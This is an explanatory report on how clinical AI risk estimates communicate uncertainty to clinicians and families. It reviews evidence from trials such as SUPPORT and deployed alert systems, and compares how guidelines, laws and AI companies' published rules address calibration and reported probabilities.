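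*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States, in which people read the results of a study on wearing glasses to prevent infection. A margin of error helped only a minority interpret the statistical uncertainty, and made people think the evidence as a whole was weaker than it was. A plain-language statement of how certain the evidence was worked better than no statement, though most participants still misjudged how sure they could be. For families, a sentence such as "this estimate comes from very few patients like your father" may therefore be a better first choice than an interval.

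Stating uncertainty has mixed effects on trust. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* concludes that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly lower trust in the number but not necessarily in its source. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, some participants found doctors more honest when they admitted uncertainty about a diagnosis, and a few thought these doctors lacked confidence.

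Very wide ranges matter most, because an honest interval for one patient can run from 8% to 58%. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* notes that some earlier studies suggest people trust a very wide range less, while another found that the public did not respond to the width at all. If families react to "55% to 65%" just as they do to "10% to 90%", the range has not conveyed how uncertain the estimate is. Reactions also differ between countries, so a hospital can't assume that a foreign result applies to its own patients.

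Some researchers fear that uncertainty will make people anxious. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports interviews about a personal COVID-19 risk calculator. Many members of the public said the tool might worry them or others, but they were talking about the risk score as a whole rather than the range around it. Some thought the range was unnecessary, perhaps because they already assumed the score was uncertain. That uncertainty did not seem to reduce their trust, but doubts about the quality of the underlying data did.

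A family deciding about life support might react differently. Among the families Kiker and colleagues studied, uncertainty was a reason for optimism, and one relative explained a hopeful estimate by saying, "So much is unknown." Such a family might hear "between 5% and 40%" as 40%. Or they might trust the doctor more for admitting doubt, and so take the middle of the range more seriously. Only an experiment with surrogates could show which effect is stronger, and it would need to measure both their understanding of the range and their own estimates of the patient's chances.

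### Who wants to know

Riley and colleagues consulted patient and public groups, some of them through STANDING Together, an initiative on the data behind health AI. Members generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction about them was, so that they could weigh their options. A group concerned with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, thought that doctors should include uncertainty intervals when explaining a choice of treatment.

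One member of that group recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a "70% chance of survival", and wondered how reliable the figure could have been. This member thought that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment and would have helped the family weigh benefits against side effects. The same person called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients that any predictive model is uncertain, but accepted that some patients and parents would not want to know. Knowing how uncertain the estimate is may make no difference if only one treatment is available.

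This is one person's view, and people who join such groups are probably more interested in medical evidence than most. But the argument does not depend on how many people agree with it. A patient who asks how reliable a 70% estimate is has a strong claim to a truthful answer, even if most patients would never ask.

Some people do not want an estimate. Of Clarke and colleagues' 120 outpatients, 36% would want to know neither their ten-year chance of survival nor their life expectancy. They mentioned fear, worry and the feeling that time was running out, and one preferred "to be ignorant". These patients were answering a hypothetical question about themselves, but a surrogate deciding for someone else may feel more obliged to know. *The One Thing Certain in the ICU Is Uncertainty* describes a study in which most surrogates wanted physicians to disclose their estimates even if these might be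 wrong.

Oppenheim and colleagues recommend asking patients and relatives whether they wish to discuss prognosis, and respecting the answer. Doctors can do this in conversation, but a system that displays its estimate on a bedside screen, or in a record that relatives can open at home, shows them the number before anyone has asked whether they want it.

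## Hospital trials and deployed systems

Between 1992 and 1994, doctors in the SUPPORT trial at five US teaching hospitals received computed survival estimates for thousands of seriously ill patients, but the patients' care did not improve. The result shows that a good estimate does not necessarily change what happens in a hospital. Later systems have had more success, mostly by giving staff a name, a colour or an instruction instead of a probability.

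### The SUPPORT trial

SUPPORT began with two years of observation at the same hospitals, covering 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues used data from this phase to build a model of survival over 180 days, described in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (1995).

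The second phase was a trial with 4,804 patients that randomly assigned the intervention to specialty groups of doctors. The doctors of 2,652 patients received each patient's probability of survival for every day up to six months, the likely results of resuscitation, and the outlook for disability at two months. A specially trained nurse discussed these forecasts and the patient's wishes with the patient, family and staff. The other 2,152 patients received usual care.

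The table compares the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (how many, how early) | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or comatose before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
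| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

Doctors may have learned a little more about their patients' wishes, but the confidence interval for days of intensive treatment excludes a reduction of more than about 13%, and reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse. Conversations about resuscitation were hardly more common (40% of patients against 37%).

Poor calibration does not explain the failure. *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* compared predicted and actual survival for 1,757 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer, divided into three groups. The model's average estimate was within 3% of actual survival in every group. But the doctors' averages were within 9%, so they could learn little from the model about such patients in general. They could still have used it to correct their estimates for individuals, since some of these differed substantially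 from the model's, about equally often in each direction.

Critics suggested that the SUPPORT intervention was ineffective because doctors ignored the nurses, because it presented information badly or because it came too late in the illness. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted the published explanations into 11 groups, examined 10 of them and found each inadequate. Several of these researchers were investigators on the trial, so they were not neutral judges of its design.

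Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000) report in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* that survival forecasts reached the medical team on time in 83% of cases, and conclude that the hospitals carried out the intervention "vigorously and completely". But in 56% of cases the patient's own account of their preferences was unavailable in the first week, so many doctors had a forecast without knowing what the patient would want.

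The eleventh explanation was that better individual decisions are the wrong target. *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions* (Lynn, Arkes and colleagues, 2000) argues that routine practice and social expectations shape the care of dying patients more than information does. Zhong and Lynn point out that where SUPPORT patients died depended strongly on how many local hospital beds were available. They also question how much precision patients need. Patients who accepted that they had at least a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care, even though most remained too optimistic.

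### Names on a list

A later trial at the University of Pennsylvania relied less on its predictions. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, wanted cancer specialists to hold serious illness conversations more often. These are structured talks about what patients understand of their illness and what they want from treatment.

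Every Thursday, a model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician could open a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all at least 10%. The list described them as patients who might benefit from a conversation but did not show their estimated risks. A text message on the morning of the appointment repeated the suggestion unless the clinician had opted out. A weekly email told clinicians how many conversations they had held compared with their colleagues.

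The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which clinics switch to the intervention at different times and in random order. Analysts can then compare clinics that have started with clinics that have not in the same month. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 20,506 patients over 40 weeks. The share of high-risk appointments that led to a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The unadjusted odds of a conversation were 4.5 times as high as before. After adjustment for clinic and period, they were 2.6 times as high, so part of the rise probably had causes other than the intervention.

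It is also unclear how much the predictions contributed. The adjusted odds of a conversation also doubled for patients below the 10% cut-off, although neither the lists nor the texts mentioned them. These patients accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations held after the clinics had started. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about mortality. The emails may also have caused much of the increase, because their counts included conversations with all patients.

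Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The drop was statistically significant after adjustment, but only 24 patients in the control period received such treatment, and the result was not significant among high-risk patients alone. Hospital deaths, intensive care admissions and hospice use did not change.

By the end of the study, 35% of the patients flagged as high-risk had died, so most were still alive. That rate of false alarms is tolerable when a flag leads to a conversation that would be appropriate anyway. The model also missed many patients, since 44% of those who died were not in its high-risk group.

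Prompts don't always have such a large effect. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later randomised trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, tested prompts to clinicians, patients or both. Prompting both led to a marginal improvement in documented conversations compared with an active control.

### A recommended triage level

Emergency departments have less time to discuss risk. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool at three US emergency departments, comparing the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues including Taylor, describes the tool and analyses its financial effects.

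When a patient arrives, the tool uses age, vital signs, the main complaint and existing illnesses to estimate the probabilities of critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and any hospital admission. If either of the first two crosses a set threshold, the tool recommends one of the two most urgent levels. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level with reasons in plain language, but no probabilities, and may choose a different level.

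After the tool's introduction, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%. The share in level 3, where waits tend to be longest, fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, falling from 311 to 292. Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of this reduction to the tool, after adjusting for other differences.

They also link the tool to a 9.6% rise in visits, but it probably caused only part of that rise. If a department has a fixed number of hours of care to offer, making visits 5% shorter leaves room for about 5% more. The tool went live at different sites between May 2021 and April 2023, so demand returning after the pandemic could account for much of the rest.

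Shorter visits also don't show that it was safe to assign more patients to levels 4 and 5. That depends on how many of those additional patients turned out to be critically ill, which an analysis of throughput and revenue does not measure. The number of needless escalations matters too, though by subtraction the share of patients in the two most urgent levels fell from about 27% to 25%.

### Alerts from the Deterioration Index

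The Epic Deterioration Index comes from the company whose sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan. It uses 31 measurements from the hospital record to give each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, and updates the score every 15 minutes. It predicts a call to the rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to the ward), a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death.

Stanford Hospital first tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients and set the alert at a score of 65. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), four out of five alerts at that score were false alarms (20% precision), and the alerts caught one in five of the events 6 to 18 hours ahead (20% recall). By the threshold rule, these alerts are worthwhile if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a needless alert.

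The Stanford alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor with an instruction to meet and work through a checklist. In a cohort of 9,938 patients, the intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The patients were not randomised. The result is also hard to interpret because a doctor who has already met the nurse at the bedside has less need to call the rapid response team, so fewer calls do not necessarily mean that fewer patients deteriorated.

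RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the same index to prompt more of those calls. Becker's describes in *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* how staff adjusted the alerts after finding them oversensitive, and chose to send them to the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse. The score appears in the patient's record in green below 30 and in yellow from 30 to 59. At 60 it turns red, and the system notifies the team on their mobile devices. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, adds that the system suppresses the notification for patients already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, and for those with a similar alert in the past six hours.

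Researchers from the group and Rutgers University compared high-risk patients treated before and after the rollout at 11 hospitals. The study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, included 23,132 patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

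After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Pennic describes this as an 18% reduction in mortality, but odds and risks differ when deaths are this common. Lowering the odds by 18% from a starting risk of 23.1% gives a risk of about 19.8%. That is a 14% reduction, or roughly 3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. If the system caused the whole reduction, about four extra stays included a team visit for each death prevented. The health group's account gives no false-alarm rate, but four visits per death prevented would be a very good result even if the other three achieved nothing.

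The way RWJBarnabas uses the index also makes its accuracy harder to check later. Calls to the rapid response team are among the events the index predicts, so an alert that prompts a call can cause the event it predicted.

### The limits of before-and-after comparisons

Both the triage study and the New Jersey study compare one period with an earlier one, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the results. The New Jersey hospitals introduced a sepsis alert and a formal review of deaths around the same time, according to AONL's 2024 notice *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*. They also trained staff and changed how the response teams worked. RWJBarnabas Health credits the combination, and Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm". No hospital in the comparison made the other changes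 without the index.

Patients also change over time, so a simple before-and-after comparison can understate a benefit as well as exaggerate it. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* reports that deaths at one hospital fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges after it introduced such a team. The later patients were sicker on average, and mortality had been rising beforehand. Adjusting for that trend raised the estimated reduction from 11% to about 17%.

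Decisions to limit treatment also make death rates harder to interpret. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, the death rate among patients who triggered a notification fell from 22.0% to 17.3%, almost the same drop as in New Jersey. With only 669 such patients, the difference could be due to chance. Doctors also began writing do-not-resuscitate orders earlier. Of the patients with such an order, 35% had it before the first notification in the control period and 52% in the later period. If a study leaves out patients once they move to comfort care, earlier decisions to limit treatment can lower the recorded death rate without anyone living longer.

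The New Jersey study is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it selected patients by their score. The index uses nursing assessments and vital signs. If staff began recording these more often after the rollout, more patients with a brief abnormality would have reached a score of 60, and the high-risk group would have included more people who were never in great danger. Adjusting for patients' risk removes this effect only if the adjustment captures how ill they really were.

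A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one that tested a warning system based on nurses' entries in the record, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is much stronger evidence that an early warning can save lives, but the trial tested a different model. NEJM Journal Watch describes the results for systems based on vital signs and laboratory values as mixed.

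### Using a score for alerts and telling people the number

The New Jersey figures show that a score can help patients without being a calibrated risk of death. Before the rollout, 23.1% of patients who reached a score of 60 died, so anyone who read "60" as a 60% chance of dying would have overestimated the risk by a factor of more than two. The gap is partly because the index also predicts less serious events, and nothing suggests that its developers meant the score as a probability of dying. The alert still works because the hospitals chose a threshold to suit the scale.

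For this kind of use, the score has to rank patients well in the hospital that uses it. The hospital also has to know what share of flagged patients go on to deteriorate, so it can judge whether the alerts are worth the staff's time. Measuring that share amounts to checking calibration at one point with local data. Stanford's cut-off of 65 and New Jersey's of 60 were local choices, and a third hospital should not adopt either without testing it locally.

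A locally chosen threshold can also stop working. Suppose a change in how nurses record breathing rates adds 10 points to everyone's score. The ranking stays the same, but patients who used to score 50 now set off the alarm. A list of the six highest-risk patients, as in Pennsylvania, would not change. But a list based only on rank would name six patients even in a week when nobody was very ill. Manz and colleagues presumably added the 10% minimum for this reason, but it makes the list depend on calibration again.

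By contrast, a family told "60%" cannot adjust a threshold to compensate for scores that run too high. They need a calibrated estimate of the risk under the treatment they are considering. Evidence that a hospital's alerts are useful, or even that they reduced deaths in a trial, does not establish that the score provides such an estimate. Where staff can see a score from 0 to 100, a tired doctor could easily repeat it to a relative as a percentage.

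Comparing hospitals also requires calibrated predictions. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 deaths, and a model predicts 100 at the first and 125 at the second. The second appears to have prevented a fifth of its expected deaths. But if its staff order more blood tests and so record more abnormal results, the model may have overestimated its patients' risk, and the two hospitals may be equally good. Choosing a separate alert threshold for each hospital does not correct this.

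SUPPORT shows that calibration does not guarantee a benefit either. Its estimates were accurate on average and reached most doctors on time, yet care did not change. The later systems listed which patients staff should see or what they should do next. That difference may help explain the different results, but the trials also differ in their decade, patients and goals, and the Pennsylvania prompts had little effect on the end-of-life outcomes that SUPPORT targeted. No trial has tested this directly by giving some clinicians the probability and others only the patient's name, with the same reminders for both.

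### A forecast of days in rehabilitation

The nH Predict tool is a case of false precision outside the hospital ward. It forecasts how many days of care a patient will need in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after a hospital stay, not whether the patient will survive. NaviHealth developed the tool. UnitedHealth Group, a large American insurer that also runs private Medicare plans for older people, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

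According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If stays for similar patients average 20 days with a standard deviation of 7 days, even a model that predicted this average exactly would often be wrong by several days for an individual, because patients recover at different speeds. Errors can cancel out over many patients, so a 1% goal for the average stay would be less unrealistic, but it would still pressure staff to fit patients' stays to the forecast.

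Such a goal can also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. If payment stops on the projected day, many patients will leave that day whether or not they have recovered, and their recorded discharge dates will match the forecast. Predictions of death can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

UnitedHealth disputes that the tool worked this way. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, said the tool helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). If so, the forecast should not have determined when any patient's coverage ended, which makes the 1% goal hard to explain.

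The families of two deceased members sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*).

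In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, granting all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised it months earlier. As of August, the court had not decided whether the forecasts had determined anyone's coverage.

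## Laws, guidelines and developers' rules on reported probabilities

As of December 2026, none of the main laws, guidelines and company rules on medical risk estimates limits how far a stated risk may differ from the observed frequency. Some require developers to disclose how they tested a model. Others set out how researchers, doctors or language models should express uncertainty. Which ones apply to an estimate depends mostly on who produces it, who reads it and how soon the reader has to act.

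### Reporting and appraising research

The main checklist for publishing a prediction model is TRIPOD+AI, which has 27 items and replaced a 2015 version. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) report in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that they chose the items partly through two surveys of specialists, the second with 200 participants from 27 countries. Under the checklist, researchers should specify "all measures and plots used" to evaluate a model, and calibration is one of the three examples given. They should also give performance estimates "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups", and describe any recalibration.

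Some items would reveal faults described in earlier sections. Researchers who trained a model as if deaths and survivals were equally common should explain how they corrected the inflated risks. Researchers should also report which treatments patients received, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a 95% risk of death assumes continued life support.

The confidence intervals that TRIPOD+AI asks for describe a model's average performance, not the uncertainty about one patient. A study could report a narrow interval for the AUROC of a model whose estimates for individual patients are very unstable. The checklist covers only reporting and "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". Researchers who find very poor calibration and report it fully have followed every item. Since calibration appears only as an example, researchers who measured only the AUROC, and said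 so, could arguably claim the same.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging whether a study's results are believable. Of its 34 questions, 16 are about how researchers developed the model and 18 are about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, reviewers using the tool rated a study at low risk of bias only if it did well in all four areas, and it failed an area if any answer was "no" or "probably no". They also judged separately whether each study's patients, predictors and outcome suited the review's question.

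A study that ignores calibration should do badly in the analysis part. But a low risk of bias means only that the reported performance is credible, so a careful study showing that a model overstates deaths twelvefold could still get the best possible rating.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist from 2022, covers the first small studies of an AI system in live clinical use. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints its 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the system's intended users and "its planned integration in the care pathway", how it displays its output, what errors occurred and how often staff agreed with it. No item is specifically about calibration, so the checklist is more useful for studying how staff interpret a display, for instance whether they take a missing estimate to mean low risk.

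All three are guidelines for research. A company that sells a model without publishing a study has no need to follow any of them.

### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for uses it classes as high-risk. Those listed in Annex III include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Developers of high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*).

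Article 15 specifies neither a metric nor a minimum figure. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A developer could therefore declare an AUROC of 0.93 for a model like the one Lee and colleagues tested, without mentioning that the model greatly overstated the risk of death. A regulator might object that AUROC is not the relevant metric for a system that displays probabilities, but the article's wording does not settle whether that objection is correct.

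The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce "the risk of possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This requirement would cover a model that retrains itself on deaths its own predictions helped to cause. It does not clearly cover a fixed model that engineers replace every two years, although such deaths would also enter the next version's training data.

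Other articles require developers to state in the instructions, where appropriate, how their systems perform for specific groups, and to monitor the systems after release. Developers must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard the output and stay alert to automation bias.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, they will now apply from 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

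A triage system can fall into either group. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, state that triage systems "may qualify as medical devices" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). A system that does qualify, and that needs an independent assessor's approval, follows the device route and the later date. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told Eglovitch that the approval requirement covers roughly Class IIa devices and above. EU device law puts software in higher classes when its errors could cause death or serious harm, so most models that estimate a patient's risk of dying will probably have until August 2028. The same route would cover an intensive-care model that isn't used for triage.

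If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore install a triage tool in November 2027 and use it for years without its developer declaring an accuracy metric under the Act. If regulators counted recalibration as a significant change, developers of older systems would have a reason not to fix bad calibration.

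The duties could also change before they apply. The 2026 regulation allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move the AI requirements for medical devices into the ordinary device approval process.

### The FDA's line between slow and urgent decisions

In the United States, some decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on which software does. To stay outside device regulation, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must support the professional's judgement without directing it, and it must allow the professional to "independently review the basis" for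 its recommendations. Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device, which would include a tool that tells surrogates a patient's chance of survival.

The treatment of risk scores has become more lenient. The previous guidance, from 2022, treated a risk probability or score for a specific condition as a mark of a device, as King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* describes. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the new version does not permit scoring in general. It does give examples of risk scores for which the FDA intends not to enforce the device rules, and pairs them with similar software that it will continue to regulate:

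| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues its oversight |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart or circulatory events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, for planning and shared decisions | Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

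Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is also a device, and so is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to alert staff to a deteriorating patient. The FDA names no products, but the second type resembles the alerts at Stanford and in New Jersey.

The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because of automation bias. It argues that people rely more on a computer when they have no time to consider anything else. This is plausible, but the FDA cites only a 2004 conference paper for it, and more recent experiments with clinicians mostly lacked time pressure.

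Rules that classify software as a medical device based on urgency do not reflect how much harm a wrong probability can do. A patient could turn down a lung transplant that would have saved them because their risk of dying after it was overestimated. Doctors and families often discuss life support over several days, so an estimate used in those discussions is less clearly a medical device than a sepsis alarm is. But that estimate needs to be calibrated because the family relies on the number itself, whereas the alarm needs only a well-chosen threshold.

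The FDA recommends that developers who want to stay outside device regulation describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The description should let doctors see whether the data resemble their own patients and whether there are "sub-populations with untested or highly variable algorithm performance". In one example, a developer used 100,000 cases from ten sites to train a tool for planning follow-up after mammograms. The tool is still a device, because the developer did not explain which inputs the tool used or whether the validation data were independent of the training data.

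The FDA also recommends that the output include "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, such as missing or corrupted data. A doctor could then see, for example, that a 12% risk came from a record with no blood tests. Few of the texts address the honesty of a single estimate so directly. But the guidance is not binding, sets no minimum for calibration and does not recommend reporting an interval with the estimate.

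### US disclosure rules for predictive tools

Most American hospitals use record systems certified under a federal programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). In a final rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) introduced certification criteria for decision support. If a certified system comes with a predictive tool, its developer must give users what is now known as a model card, which includes the tool's intended use and training data, its validity and fairness in testing, and the developer's plans for monitoring it. The rule does not prescribe a measure of validity, so a card can give an AUROC and omit calibration. A developer can also state that it has no information on external validation.

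A proposed rule called HTI-5 could end these duties. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC's page still described the rule as a proposal in August 2026, so the 2024 duties remained in force then.

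According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office justifies removing the model card requirement by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compares model cards to nutrition labels. Without the cards, developers could still disclose much the same information to stay outside device regulation, but hospitals would lose a standard place to look for it.

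### Advice on talking to patients and families

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration published minimum criteria for them in 2014. To qualify for certification, an aid or its supporting technical document must give the uncertainty around the aid's probabilities. Under further criteria, which match the evidence on families fairly well, an aid should state the group of people and the period each number covers, and use the same denominator for every option.

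The criterion on uncertainty is easy to satisfy, because designers can either give a range or use a phrase such as "our best estimate", which does not tell a family how wide the range is. The collaboration had in mind figures from published research, such as how often a drug causes a side effect, rather than risks that a model calculates for one person. Its criteria therefore do not include a check of the model's calibration.

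Medical societies are more cautious about predicting outcomes in critical illness. The American Heart Association's 2022 guideline on bleeding in the brain advises doctors not to rely on a severity score alone to forecast a patient's outcome or to limit life support. The 2021 guidelines from the European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine cover patients who remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest. They advise doctors to consider a poor outcome likely only if at least two signs of severe brain damage agree, and normally to wait at least three days before judging. Otherwise doctors should keep observing the patient and reassess, which defers the judgment to a later time rather than to another person.

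The two European societies also come closest to setting a numerical tolerance. In 2014 they reserved their strongest rating for signs with a narrow confidence interval and a false-positive rate below 5%, where a false positive is a patient who recovers well despite the sign. Even with no false positives, researchers need about 72 patients who recovered well before the upper end of the 95% interval falls to 5%, because 0.95 to the power of 72 is about 0.025. The rating applies to clinical signs, not to a model's stated probabilities, and it is vulnerable to self-fulfilling predictions.

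### What AI companies publish

According to the section on uncertainty in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, a model's expressed confidence should match its actual confidence, and the model should take particular care when an error would have serious consequences. It should normally express uncertainty in ordinary language, and give percentages if the user wants them or they would clearly help. Ordinary language is a poor default for a family asking about survival, because people interpret phrases such as "almost certain" so differently.

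Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic lists calibration as a component of honesty and says Claude should admit when it does not know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Like OpenAI's document, the constitution sets this aim without specifying a measure of calibration or a minimum standard. Despite OpenAI's stated aim, its GPT-6 Sol was overconfident on every medical benchmark in Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's tests.

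HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's main public test of how models handle health questions, consists of 5,000 realistic conversations for which physicians wrote marking criteria. One of its themes is responding under uncertainty, so a model can earn points for hedging where a physician would. But the test does not compare the probabilities a model states with how often it is right or how often patients die. OpenAI did measure calibration with SimpleQA, a 2024 test of general knowledge, by asking models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and found them overconfident.

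A scoring rule from OpenAI researchers would reward abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

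p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The penalty has the same form as the trade-off behind a decision threshold, so doctors could set t for a triage test according to how much worse a wrong answer is than a deferral.

In its model card for MedGemma, a family of open medical models released in 2025, Google makes developers responsible for validating the model for their own use. Google does not intend the outputs to inform diagnosis or treatment directly. The card's test results mainly measure accuracy, not calibration.

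### How the texts compare

The table shows what each text requires or recommends. "None" means that the text has no specific provision.

| Text | Calibration evidence | Local validation | Interval or evidence strength | Permission to abstain | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | An example of what to report | Differences between training and test settings | Confidence intervals for performance, with subgroups | None, but a plan for poor or missing data | None |
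| PROBAST+AI | Part of the bias assessment | Fit with the intended use | None for single patients | None | None |
| DECIDE-AI | None | Description of setting and users | None | None | Errors during early use |
| EU AI Act (from 2027 or 2028) | "Relevant" accuracy metrics, not named | Data suited to the intended setting | None | Staff can disregard the output | Duty of the developer |
| FDA guidance | Description of validation results | Enough detail to compare with own patients | Missing or unusual data for this patient | None | None |
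| US health-IT rule | Validity measures, not named | Results from other and local data, if available | None | Warnings about unsuitable uses | Description of the developer's plans |
| Decision-aid standards | None | None | Uncertainty around probabilities | None | Date and update policy |
| European cardiac arrest guidelines | Error rates of clinical signs | None | Confidence intervals for error rates | Wait and reassess | None |
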